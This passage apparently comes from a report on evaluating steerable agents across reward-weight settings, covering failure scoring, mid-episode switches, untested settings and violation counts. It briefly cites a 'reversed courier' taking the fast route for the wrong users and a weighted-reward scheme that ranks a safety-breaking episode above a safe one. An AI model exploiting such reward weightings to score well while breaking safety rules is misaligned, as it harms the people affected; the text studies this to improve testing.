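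For both switches and smooth dials, the tester can also use the recorded results to check whether the agent would have scored higher at each setting with the behaviour it showed at another. The obedient courier would never have scored higher. The reversed courier loses 4.5 points at a deliveries weight of 0.75 because it used the available fast route for the wrong users. An agent with only one behaviour also passes this check, so the tester has to look at the range of results too. For a threshold or a target return, the tester can compare the result directly with the request, for example by measuring the average margin when the operator asks for an average of 4.

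The tester should decide how to score failures before the test begins. Huang and colleagues gave a robot no further reward after a fall, so even a graceful walk scored poorly if it ended early. When they averaged only over the time before the fall, all the scores rose, but the same methods still scored best. They also warn that the two frameworks define a fall differently, so the fall rates of 8% in one and 0.3% in the other are not comparable. The tester should keep the failure rate for each setting, since an average of 8% over 75 settings could come from a robot that always falls at six of them and never at the rest.

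When the setting changes in the middle of an episode, the agent may be in a situation that it would never have entered under the new setting. A courier already on the fast route cannot immediately restore its margin when the operator asks for safety. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched their Tetris agent halfway through a 1,000-step game, from dropping pieces and clearing lines to rotation alone. After a short delay, which they attribute to the memory in its network, the agent rotated pieces much more often. This was a single illustrative game. A proper test would repeat the switch at many moments and in both directions, and record how long the agent takes to adapt and what goes wrong in the meantime.

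Tests of new settings often cover only the easy case, where the new settings fall within the range used in training. For example, He and colleagues trained their language model at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then tried random weights and found no obvious loss of quality. They acknowledge that every new setting lay between two used in training. A harder test would be to train on weights between 0.2 and 0.8 and then test at 0.95. Huang and colleagues tested settings drawn from the same distribution as in training and left settings outside it to future work.

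Violations need to be counted separately because averages can stay high while the worst cases get worse. In one of Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, a model trained with GRPO kept almost the full average reward for short answers, but after about 400 training steps the length of the longest answer in each batch grew sharply. Weighted totals can also hide violations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, gives the example of an episode that scores 8 on its goal but breaks a safety rule. When safety is one of five normalized rewards in GDPO, that episode can get a higher advantage than a safe episode that scores 5.

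Counting violations takes many episodes when there are many settings. Ruling out a violation rate above 5% takes 59 episodes without a violation at one setting, or 4,425 across 75 settings. Even then, the test covers only those 75 settings, and a policy whose behavior changes abruptly may act differently between them. The number of episodes stays manageable if users can choose from only a few fixed settings.
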